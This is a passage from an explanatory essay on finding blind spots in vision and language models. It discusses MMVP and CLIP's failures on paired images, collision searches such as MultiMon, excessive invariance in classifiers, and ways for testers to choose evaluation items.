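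Newer results are much higher, but some are scored by question instead of by pair. *ESC* (2026) reports MMVP scores both ways, and guessing gets 50% by question. Wizwand's *vision understanding* page, which collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5 at 86.33%. This must be a score by question, because it equals 259 of 300 questions but no whole number of pairs. Depending on how many of its 41 errors share a pair, GPT-5 got between 73% and 86% of the pairs right. Wizwand's *Vision-centric Reasoning on MMVP* page lists small open models at about 74% to 78% in November 2025, apparently also by question.

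Later models have overcome most of the failures that MMVP was built to expose. A suite based on one model's blind spots can lose much of its value when developers change the image encoder or train it differently.

The researchers also tested ten versions of CLIP and similar models on matching images to short descriptions. GPT-4 had sorted the MMVP questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and the test had 15 pairs for each pattern. Larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object. On the other seven, no model matched more than 8 of the 15 pairs.

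Fifteen pairs is a small sample. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) measured overall scores of 12.6% and 17.8% for two versions of the original CLIP, and warns against interpreting single categories because one pair changes a category's score by 6.67 points. Low scores across ten models are more convincing than a low score from any one model.

### Whether the encoder lost the information

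Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, so they can easily differ along a direction that encodes which way a dog is facing. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with opposite labels can share enough other content to be justifiably similar. The difficulty is then to find the direction that matters for the task.

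Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder*, tested whether the information is still present. They compared CLIP with three language models connected to the same CLIP image encoder, whose weights stayed fixed during training. One test, What'sUp, uses pairs of photographs that differ only in how two objects are arranged, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate.

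| Model | What'sUp left/right, by image | What'sUp left/right, by pair | MMVP, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 36.0% |
| Phi-3-V | 97.6% | 95.1% | 30.7% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 98.1% | 96.1% | 50.0% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

CLIP's scores on What'sUp are close to what the argument from identical states predicts. It got 49% of the images right but only 1.9% of the pairs, so it got exactly one image right in about 94% of pairs. Random guessing would do so in only half the pairs.

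But the other three models got nearly all of these pairs right using the same encoder, so the encoder had not lost the information. CLIP compares a caption with a single summary vector of the image, while the other models receive 576 patch vectors, each describing a small part of the image. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector, its score by pair fell from 68.9% to 8.7%.

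Giving CLIP the patch vectors and their positions and training it further raised its score only to 22.3%, still below chance, so how a model extracts information matters as well as whether it has access to it.

Clustering inputs by one pooled vector has the same problem. The model's later layers may use token vectors that the pooled vector summarises badly, so two inputs can be close in the clustering even though the model easily distinguishes them. The argument from identical states doesn't apply to such a pair, because the later layers receive more than the pooled vector. Another pooling rule may separate the pair.

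MMVP leaves more doubt about what the encoder represents. Even the best of the three models failed on half of MMVP's pairs, and these experiments don't show whether the encoder had lost the details or the models had failed to extract them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found that giving LLaVA-1.5 vectors from DINOv2 as well as CLIP raised its score from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs. The researchers had chosen pairs that DINOv2 separates, which gave it an advantage, but they report similar improvements with two other vision models.

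### Searching for collisions in text

The search for CLIP's blind pairs extended an earlier method for text. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, which searches a collection of text for inputs that produce the same output but should not. A language model such as GPT-4 then describes what the pairs have in common, and that description can be used to produce more examples.

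MultiMon found 14 kinds of failure in CLIP's text encoder, each covering hundreds of inputs. In one, the encoder ignores quantifiers, so it treats "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" alike. The same inputs caused failures in Midjourney 5.1, DALL-E and a video generator. If a generator receives nearly the same vector for both descriptions, its later steps have little information for drawing different numbers of books.

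A tester who samples from clusters for variety tends to keep only one of the two shelf descriptions, because they look like near-duplicates. MultiMon selects both because they are similar. A tester can combine the approaches by sampling across clusters and then adding pairs of inputs from the same cluster that have different correct answers.

But any such search needs an outside standard for deciding when two outputs should differ, because most inputs that a model represents alike, such as two paraphrases of a question, should get the same answer.

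### Changes that leave a classifier's activations alone

Different inputs can produce much more similar internal states in an image classifier than in a language model. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a network that compresses it to a few thousand activations has to give some different images almost the same activations. This is harmless if those images differ only in irrelevant detail.

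Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that networks also ignore changes that matter. For almost any image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or in ImageNet, they could change the content that determines its class without changing the network's hidden activations. The altered image could show a different class while the network still gave the old answer. Clusters of those activations would not separate the original from the altered image.

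The researchers partly blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. It rewards a network for predicting the right label, which may take only one reliable clue. If every boat in the training data is on water, for example, a network can learn to recognise boats by the water, and training does little to make it represent the hull.

Training against a different weakness can make this one worse. Developers often train classifiers to keep the same answer when an attacker makes small changes to an image. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained this way are more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that alter the correct answer. Some of those changes are small enough that the training teaches the classifier to ignore them.

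These experiments show that the argument from identical states applies to real networks. Because they use altered images, they don't show how often such pairs occur in a natural collection.

### Starting from observed errors

A tester can avoid the problem by choosing questions based on the model's mistakes instead of its activations. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with social-media posts that showed leading models failing at easy tasks. They used these and other examples to define categories of basic ability, then wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts.

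The benchmark has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Close variants are likely to produce similar internal states in a model, so a suite that took one question from each cluster could easily miss these inconsistencies.

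Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Because this is a share of errors rather than an error rate, it depends partly on how many of the questions involve images. Extra reasoning also helped far less with visual perception than with text, as one would expect if the models had missed details that later reasoning could not recover. But the models could also have represented those details and failed to use them, as CLIP did with the mug and plate.

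Selecting by errors also misses some failures. Someone has to notice a failure or think of a question that might cause one, and the filter discards questions that all five models answered correctly, even if another model would fail them. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues for establishing, independently of model performance, that people can solve the questions. Its 2,876 questions cover seven categories of visual tasks that people find easy.

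### A second model's representation

Retraining the dictionary or changing the clustering method can recover only distinctions that the activations contain. To find distinctions that the tested model does not represent, a tester needs information from outside the model. A second model's representation is the easiest source to use because it requires no graded answers. The tester embeds the whole pool with both models and looks for pairs that are close together in the tested model's representation but far apart in the second model's. Domino also uses an outside representation, clustering inputs by their CLIP embeddings, but does not include a search for such pairs.

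People still have to inspect the pairs, because the second model may separate two photographs based on their backgrounds, a difference the tested model should ignore. The method also misses any difference that neither model represents.

Models with similar training often fail in the same ways. Some share a component, as LLaVA and InstructBLIP share CLIP's image encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found that these models' scores on the nine visual patterns correlated with CLIP's at more than 0.7. With only nine patterns, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and some patterns may be hard for any model. The experiments with the fixed encoder also show that a model can do much better than the encoder's summary vector would suggest.

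Models that share no components can still miss the same details. Training a model to match images to captions does little to make it represent details that captions rarely mention, such as the direction a dog is facing. Adding images or enlarging the network doesn't change this if the captions still omit those details. This may be why ten CLIP-like models of different sizes, trained on different data, had trouble with the same seven patterns.

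*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks into eleven causes. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Part of this agreement probably comes from the tasks, since a question about whether a sofa fits through a door is likely to lead to mistakes about size. Still, the agreement is a reason not to assume that different models make unrelated errors.

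Suppose a second model fails to represent 10% of all relevant distinctions. If its gaps are unrelated to the tested model's, it represents 90% of the distinctions the tested model lacks. If similar training leads it to share 80% of the tested model's gaps, it represents only 20% of those distinctions. A tester should therefore prefer a second model with a different training objective and different data, even if it is less capable overall.

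### Labelled errors and human categories

Graded answers can reveal a blind spot that every available model shares. If a benchmark has an answer key, the tester can take each item the model got wrong and look at its nearest neighbours in the model's representation space. If the model gave the same answer to a neighbour whose correct answer is different, this suggests that the model is missing whatever distinguishes the two items. In multiple-choice tests, the tester should compare the content of the answers rather than their letters, since two unrelated questions can both have the answer B.

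This search takes little effort when the labels already exist, but it depends on their accuracy. If someone mislabels a dog's direction, two photographs that should get the same answer will look like a collision.

Human categories add distinctions that people already know matter. A tester who divides each cluster of dog images by the direction the dog is facing will include dogs facing both ways, even if the model doesn't represent direction. Categories can also reveal kinds of input missing from the pool, because someone can list what the suite should contain before looking at the pool. They don't help with distinctions that nobody thinks to list.

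### A reserved random sample

The tester can also set aside part of the labelling budget for inputs drawn at random from the whole pool. This sample can include failures even when no model or person has represented the distinction that would reveal them. Suppose a tester can label 1,000 answers and reserves 200 of those labels for the random sample. If the model fails on a kind of input that makes up 1% of the pool, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one such input.

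For a kind that makes up 0.1% of the pool, the chance falls to 18%, and the tester would need about 3,000 random draws to raise it to 95%. The tester also can't tell from a single failure what kind of input causes it, so they would still have to test similar inputs.

A reserved sample drawn from the pool can't include anything the pool lacks. If the pool is an old benchmark, the tester should draw the reserved items from recent real use, provided this is legal and respects users' privacy. Those items can include new kinds of request, but not requests that users have yet to make.
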